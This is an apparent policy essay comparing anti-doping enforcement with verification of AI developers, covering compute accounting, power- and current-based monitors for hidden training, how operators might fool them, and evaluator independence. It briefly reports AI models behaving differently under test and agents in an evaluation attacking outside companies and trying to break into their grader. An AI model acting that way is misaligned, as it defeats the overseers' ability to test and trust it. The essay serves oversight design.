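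Such a record would have helped in the Russian case, where WADA depended on a whistleblower's copy of the Moscow laboratory's database. If WADA had received a hash of the database every day, a copy with messages planted in 2019 would not have matched the hashes from 2013. Hashes would not have exposed the false negatives that staff entered at the time, because a hash can show that a record hasn't changed but not that it was true to begin with.

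An operator can also delete the file and keep only the hash, which is useless alone. The agreement would need to treat a missing file as a breach, just as anti-doping rules treat three whereabouts failures as a violation even if every sample was clean. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Some files would be lost by accident, so the rules would have to specify how many copies a developer must keep and for how long.

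### Accounting for computing use

The biological passport compares an athlete's blood with what earlier readings predict, so it can point to doping without identifying the drug. An attestor could similarly compare the computing a data centre performed with the work its operator declared. A large gap would suggest hidden work, even if nobody knew what the work was.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use for each customer:

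operations = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds):

10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 × 100,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶

If the operator's declared jobs account for 95% of this, about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations a month remain unexplained. The unexplained total passes 10²⁵ operations after about 58 days.

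That number has legal significance. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives the developer extra duties. The act doesn't forbid such models. But if all the missing operations went into training one model, an operator could cross the threshold in two months without declaring anything. In a larger cluster it would take much less time:

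| Share of computing unexplained | Days to pass 10²⁵ with 100,000 chips | Days with 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 289 | 29 |
| 5% | 58 | 6 |
| 10% | 29 | 3 |

A seemingly small accounting error can therefore hide a large model. As researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, a cheat can also train a more capable model within the same gap. Scher and Thiergart list these efficiency gains among the main difficulties of verification.

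Utilisation is the easiest number to manipulate. An operator that ran its declared jobs at 40% utilisation but reported 38% could use 5% of the cluster's time for something else, and the declared hours would still add up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that a cloud company cross-check its totals against the hours it billed, which helps when the customer and the company have opposite interests. This check isn't available for a developer that uses its own data centre, because it doesn't bill itself. Customers could also split their work among several cloud companies, so those companies would have to share information.

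The attestor therefore needs evidence that the declared jobs happened and took as long as the operator claims. In one method, described by Baker and colleagues, the operator keeps records of each job, and the verifier re-runs selected parts on a separate, physically secure cluster to see whether they give the recorded results. The operator would have to trust that cluster not to leak its models and data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival states. Such trust may be easier to establish between companies that already accept the same courts. Researchers still need reliable ways to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial re-run, and to estimate how efficiently a declared job could have run.

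### Measuring the electricity

Power use could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's records. About once a second, chips training a large model calculate, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange results, drawing less. Answering users' questions (inference) has no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm in readings from a meter outside the operator's control, even when the cycle's speed drifts.

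In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle worked well. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs.

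In small training experiments, hiding also required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. Similarly, an athlete who takes tiny doses to stay within the passport's limits gives up part of the benefit.

All the power readings behind these results were simulated, because the researchers had none from a real facility with many chips. The hidden run also made up 90% of the simulated AI load. Both the honest and the dishonest data centre contained small training runs totalling 5% of the load, which the method had to treat as normal background, so it would probably miss the 5% gap in the accounting example. A power meter seems better suited to finding a data centre that has secretly switched from inference to training than to finding one that diverts a little computing every day.

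The closest match to the passport is a more sensitive check on a real chip, which Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a current sensor around the supply to one processor and recorded the current during permitted work. He then trained a statistical model on only those recordings to flag anything that differed from them. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of hidden training. In continuous use, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

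Like the passport, this approach doesn't require the tester to anticipate every method of cheating. Kimpson notes that earlier detectors, which learned from examples of training, were accurate in ordinary conditions, but their accuracy fell as low as 43% against one disguise missing from those examples.

It also has the passport's main weakness. An athlete who was already doping at the first test gets a misleading personal range, and an operator can corrupt a chip's baseline in the same way. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training, split into 18 five-second periods, to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm level. The model then missed one kind of hidden training completely, and it raised no extra alarms on permitted work that could have warned the inspector. It still detected undisguised training, so checking it that way didn't expose the problem either. Inspectors would therefore need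 to control what a chip runs while they record the baseline, and repeat the recording when the operator adds a new kind of permitted work.

False alarms would be another problem at full scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An attestor would have to combine signals from many chips and investigate only patterns that lasted. As with a passport flag, an alarm should lead to an inspection before anyone alleges a breach.

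Kimpson tested only one chip running a small model, with an operator who didn't adapt to the detector, so the method is still far from use in a large data centre. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that operators could probably get around checks based on chips, network equipment and sensors until research had advanced substantially. They thought whistleblower programmes and staff interviews were closer to ready because these need little new technology. This fits the Russian case, where investigators learned from a whistleblower's evidence which bottles and files to examine.

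### Where the comparison fails

Even perfect checks of this kind would establish only which model a developer trained, tested and used, not whether it was safe. WADA publishes a list of banned substances, and a chemist can usually tell whether a bottle contains one. No similar list exists for dangerous capabilities. Whether a model can help someone attack a computer network depends on the user's skill, the model's tools and the target's defences, all of which change.

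Developers could avoid this problem by promising to limit something measurable, such as the number of operations used in training. Baker and colleagues warn that somebody would still have to show that the limit reduces the danger. A model below the limit may be more dangerous than an older one above it. Cycling's former 50% limit on red blood cells was also easy to measure, but it didn't stop riders from using EPO.

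A passed evaluation is also weaker evidence than a negative drug test. A laboratory knows roughly how small an amount of each drug it can detect. Evaluators often can't say how likely they were to find a capability if the model had it, because a better prompt, more time or a new tool might have revealed one they missed. A developer could also train the model on the test questions, or on very similar ones, so that it passed without being safe in other situations. Attestors would need questions that developers hadn't seen.

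Unlike a urine sample, an AI model can behave differently while it is being tested. *AI Deception* (2023) describes an early experiment with simple digital organisms in which the researcher used a test to remove those that reproduced too fast. The test unintentionally selected for organisms that reproduced slowly only while it was running.

More capable systems may interfere with their tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents from OpenAI attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei writes that they also tried to break into the system that graded them. The agents did part of the cheating themselves, and no evidence suggests that OpenAI wanted it. Anti-doping rules are based on the assumption that a person decides to cheat and that the threat of punishment can deter that person. A penalty may make a developer more careful, but it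 can't deter a model in the same way. An honest developer may also pass on a misleading result without knowing it.

WADA's double-blind samples, which look like ordinary athletes' samples to laboratory staff, suggest a partial remedy. Evaluators could make their tests resemble ordinary work, and could also examine logs of what the model did in real use. Disguising tests becomes harder as models get better at recognising artificial situations, and the logs contain customers' private information.

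The last difference is that sport can accept late detection, even though the delay harms the athletes who were cheated, because officials can still correct the results. If an evaluator discovers in 2028 that a model released in 2026 could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer can withdraw its own service, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded or stolen, or reverse an attack that has already happened. Preserved versions of the model can help investigators find out who broke a promise, and perhaps deter some developers from breaking one. For the most serious risks, the evaluation would have to come before the developer used the model at all, including for its own research.

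## Keeping an AI attestor independent of the developers and states it checks (2025 to 2026)

At the end of 2026, an attestor nearly always depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model. The developer usually also chooses the evaluator and sometimes pays it. Only one American state requires outside audits, starting in 2028. The European Union can compel access, but mainly to models that companies offer there.

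### Evaluators who work by agreement

Developers first accepted outside scrutiny through voluntary pledges. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would improve testing and share information about risks. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found better testing but no meaningful transparency or accountability. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept a pledge to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had given the institute any model before release.

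The most active outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit. In early 2026 it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. The report also states whether redacted information mattered to its conclusions.

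METR has other practices that let readers check its independence. In a March review, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a model and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. When Anthropic planned changes to a different risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences, so readers can see whether METR softened its opinion after talking to the company.

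All of this depends on the developer's continued consent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on when negotiating with the companies.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training and question the staff who make decisions about it.

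Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company expects each side to invest at least a billion dollars over five years. It also admits that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had also started work. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

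| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as at the second level |

At the second and third levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. Even METR cannot access customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its designs because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The six evaluators are not allowed to share their work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

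The lack of a veto is a real concession, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. But METR's right to publish comes from an agreement with the company it examines. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it accepts that the parallel is imperfect. In the author's view, the biggest difference is that a regulator appoints the examiners and the bank can't dismiss them.

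OpenAI has been slower. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October and said it would announce details within weeks.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of voluntary checks: internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

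Under the accord, the outside evaluator assesses only whether the company's controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. The evaluator reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the result.

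Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet to set their own standards. The text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law, but for now the president calls the approach self-policing. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027.

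### Laws in Illinois, California and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year.

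The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and published what the law requires. The developer writes that framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. But the developer can replace its auditor every year. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the next contract without anyone breaking the rule on pay (the author's inference).

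Under California's SB 813, AI developers can choose whether to hire an independent verifier. The law requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for approving "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending any that have a conflict of interest or misstate their findings. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

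Earlier versions of SB 813 were stronger in some ways. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a new state commission on AI safety, which the final law leaves out. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an even earlier proposal in which certification might have protected developers against lawsuits. That would have given them a strong reason both to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but doesn't have to accept its conclusion.

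The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally, because the act mostly covers models placed on the EU market. Illinois, by contrast, requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

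| Arrangement | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Who grants access | What becomes public | Who can punish the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators by agreement | Developer and evaluator | Varies | Developer | Whatever they agree | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; it is discussing self-funded pilots with nonprofits | Anthropic | Depends on the level of access | Nobody |
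| White House accord | Developer | Not specified | Developer | Nothing required | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | The law requires it | Summary and redacted report | State attorney general |
| California SB 813 | Developer, from a state-approved list | Usually the developer | Developer | Verifiers' methods and funding changes, reported to the state | Nobody under this law |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Public budget | The law can compel it | Mostly up to the Commission | European Commission |

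The comparisons with sport below are the author's own, as are the judgments about which remedies fit.

### A checker under its home authority's control

In Russia, a deputy sports minister decided which positive tests the laboratory would report. There is no evidence that a government controls what AI evaluators report in this way. Under most of the American arrangements, the developer has more direct control over its evaluator than the state does, because it can choose a different evaluator or limit what the evaluator sees.

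The state could still become the bigger problem. METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all American, and a foreign rival would wonder whether the US government could stop METR from publishing an awkward finding. One remedy is to use evaluators from several jurisdictions, but they would face the difficult decision of how many of them must object before a model fails.

Suppose each honest evaluator detects a dangerous capability 70% of the time and wrongly reports one in a harmless model 5% of the time, as in the earlier example. Their errors are independent. One evaluator on the panel follows its government's orders, always passing models from home and always failing those from a rival country:

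| Rule for stopping a model | Dangerous model from the biased evaluator's country is stopped | Harmless model from a rival country is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One failure among three evaluators | 91% | 100% |
| Two failures among three | 49% | 10% |
| Two failures among five | 92% | 19% |

The first rule gives every government a veto over its rivals' models, while the second lets half of the dangerous models through. Five evaluators do much better, but five foreign teams would need access to some of the most valuable software in the world. Governments would reasonably see that as an espionage risk. Anthropic doesn't fully share its model designs even with METR. It would probably show a Chinese evaluator much less, and a Chinese developer would treat an American evaluator the same way.

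### Evidence that only the developer holds

WADA could prove that Russia had altered the Moscow laboratory's database because a whistleblower had already taken out a copy. The Illinois law would leave an investigator similarly reliant on an outside copy. The auditor may read unredacted material, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer keeps the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, and the state receives a redacted version.

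The law exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might sometimes have one. But none of the audit clauses requires the developer to provide one. If an auditor and a developer later disagreed about what a log contained, the developer might have the only copy.

The obvious remedy is to deposit encrypted copies of the audit file and the most important logs with somebody else. The depositary wouldn't need to read them, and would open them only if a court or an agreed panel asked. Unlike the hashes described earlier, these copies could replace missing files.

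A store of several developers' records would be a new target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and attackers later probed its public systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. A store of several developers' records would attract more capable attackers, including governments. Keeping only logs and reports there, and leaving the models with the developers, would reduce the damage from a break-in, but the attestor would be unable to retest a model that the developer had deleted.

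### Insiders who can't safely report

WADA was slow to act on Vitaly Stepanov's warnings about Russia, and it forwarded another informant's warning to the officials she was complaining about. An AI attestor would depend on insiders at least as much as WADA does, since staff may know about an undeclared training run that no outsider has noticed.

The first public dispute came within weeks of the September pledges, when CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Public evidence doesn't settle the matter, and both accounts may be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information the evaluator needs. Balesni wrote that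 former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside evaluators. If so, the dismissals have made evaluation harder, whatever the reason for them.

SB 315 wouldn't clearly protect such employees. Its whistleblower section covers staff responsible for dealing with serious safety incidents, and it protects reports to state officials, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't list the auditor, though adding the auditor would take only one line. Another Illinois law, the Whistleblower Act, still applies and may protect some other reports.

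METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and Anthropic already encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague. A protected channel for informants would go further if the attestor had to open a case within a fixed time and could never give the employer the informant's name. The attestor would also need its own power to investigate, which WADA lacked until 2015.

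Developers can fairly object that such a channel would carry trade secrets to people who also examine their competitors. An employee might also report a danger that doesn't exist, by mistake or out of resentment. The attestor could limit both problems by having a small, separate team receive reports and banning its members from working for rival companies for some time afterwards. That would make recruiting harder in a field with very few qualified evaluators.

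### Penalties that give way to the need for access

In 2018 WADA reinstated Russia's national anti-doping agency in exchange for a promise of data, because it had no other way into the laboratory. An AI evaluator that works by agreement also depends on the developer for access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, for example, but it controls what METR sees next. An evaluator that finds a developer has withheld logs therefore faces a milder form of WADA's choice. It can publish the finding and risk being shut out of the next model, or it can accept a promise that the logs will arrive later.

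Compulsory audits reduce this problem, but some of it remains where penalties are small. SB 315 allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company covered by the audit rule earns about $1.4 million a day, so its first fine would be less than a day's revenue. A repeat offender with a 50% chance of being caught would still expect to profit from breaking a promise if doing so brought in more than $1.5 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days' revenue, which would matter even to a very large company.

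A more useful remedy may be to set the consequences before anyone knows who will face them. For example, an attestation could expire after six months unless the attestor renewed it, and lapse sooner if the developer refused access for 30 days. The attestor wouldn't need to accuse anyone of cheating, and its managers would have no penalty to negotiate.

Automatic rules can be harsh on a developer that misses a deadline because of a technical failure. Judges may also reduce the penalties later, as CAS did when it halved those WADA wanted for Russia. In a voluntary scheme, a developer whose attestation is about to lapse can leave. It will hesitate only if the attestation is valuable, perhaps because rivals have promised restraint only towards companies that have one, or because large customers require it.

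### Money as pressure

An AI evaluator with one large client is more exposed to pressure from a funder withholding money than WADA was when the United States withheld its dues. If Anthropic stopped paying Accenture for evaluation work, Accenture would lose all its income from that work.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use its model, Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture wouldn't meet that standard, so even if it did careful technical work,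 a rival developer would have little reason to rely on its verdict.

METR has avoided some of this pressure by raising its own money, with around 71 million dollars committed in the six months to August 2026. But donations can't easily fund inspections of every developer for decades, and donors may lose interest or have their own views about what METR should find.

A multi-year pool would spread the risk that a developer stops paying. Suppose an attestor costs 60 million dollars a year and six developers pay 10 million each. If one stops paying, the attestor loses a sixth of its income, and a reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the gap for six years. Illinois already has a small levy of this kind, which requires each large developer to pay its share of what the state spends on administering the law. The state could collect the auditors' fees in the same way and pay the auditors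 itself (the author's suggestion).

The pool protects an attestor against one angry developer, but not if every developer wants easier tests. They could then press for them together, much as the Olympic movement and governments may both prefer not to uncover a scandal before the Games. Long-term funding also makes an incompetent attestor harder to replace.

### One body, competing verifiers or a public regulator

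The best argument for one common body is that every developer would face the same test, so rivals in a stag hunt could trust each other more easily once both had passed. A single body could also use what it learned from an incident at one company when it inspected the next, and no developer could choose a more lenient examiner. But nobody else would be in a position to notice its mistakes. WADA knew about the Chinese swimmers' positive tests for three years before journalists made them public.

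Competing verifiers suit a field where nobody yet knows the best way to test a model. Different teams would try different methods, and one might find what another had missed. A licensing authority could also withdraw one bad verifier's licence without stopping all inspections. The idea has spread beyond California. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would require large developers to hire government-licensed verifiers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

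The weakness is that developers choose. Suppose three licensed verifiers would pass the same dangerous model 10%, 30% and 50% of the time:

| How the developer gets its verifier | Chance that the dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| A public authority draws one at random | 30% |
| The developer picks the most lenient | 50% |
| The developer tries all three in private and publishes only a pass | 68.5% |

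Choosing verifiers by lottery and requiring each evaluation to be registered before it begins would remove most of this advantage while keeping several verifiers. The lottery wouldn't help much if very few verifiers were available. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

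Rival developers have the expertise to test each other's models, and Anthropic and OpenAI did so with their public models in 2025, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports. But a competitor is motivated to exaggerate faults as well as find them, and neither company would want the other to see its unreleased work. Mutual testing is therefore better for developing methods than for settling whether someone has broken a promise.

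Public regulators have the best claim to compulsory powers. They can enter without the developer's agreement, punish refusals, and answer to courts and elected politicians. But they may struggle to hire the right people. Haven noted in 2024 that leading AI researchers in private companies could earn almost a million dollars a year, far more than a government institute would normally pay. A regulator could instead hire licensed verifiers for the technical work and keep control of appointments, payments and penalties. Of the designs here, the author thinks this combination would work best for companies within one country. It offers much less to a foreign rival, who would have to trust the regulator's government.

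### When the state wants its developer to pass

The president's Super Intelligence Force is meant to keep America ahead of the world in AI, so some of the officials responsible for policy would not welcome a finding that delayed a leading American developer. China has a similar interest in its own companies. A state can obstruct an attestor without forging anything, by classifying the findings, refusing visas to foreign evaluators, or declaring that a model is a matter of national security.

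Outsiders may be least able to check the models that governments care about most, and existing laws already leave room for this. The Illinois act doesn't count lawful activity of the federal government as a catastrophic risk. It also lets developers follow a federal regime instead, if a state agency finds it at least as strict. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

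None of the three kinds of verifier could force its way into a data centre guarded by soldiers. A national regulator would be the easiest to capture, since the government appoints its leaders. Licensed verifiers would depend on the same government for their licences. An international body with staff and records in several countries would be harder to capture, but it could work in a state only as long as the state allowed it.

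An AI attestor would lack one advantage that WADA had. WADA could not enter the Moscow laboratory without permission either, but it could ask CAS to keep the Russian flag out of the Olympics, where the Russian government very much wanted it. No AI attestor controls an event that every state wants to join. Access to foreign markets is the closest substitute, and the EU has some of this leverage because it can order companies to withdraw models from its market. But losing that access would matter little to a state that wanted a model for its own army or intelligence service.

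An attestor could probably do no more against such a state than refuse to attest. Refusing would still be useful, because rivals would learn that they no longer had any assurance before they relied on a false one. For this to work, the attestation has to end automatically when evidence is missing, and the people who announce that it has ended have to live beyond the state's reach.

Even honest parties would put pressure on the attestor. If everyone's restraint depended on the attestation, withdrawing it could restart the race, so those who most wanted a slowdown might ask the attestor to give a state that refused inspection more time. Many supporters of WADA's 2018 deal with Russia had equally respectable motives. An agreement could reduce this pressure by setting a limited response in advance, such as letting the other developers increase their computing by a fixed amount until inspectors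 returned. The attestor could then report a refusal without ending the whole agreement, although a state that wanted the agreement to fail could keep refusing until it did.
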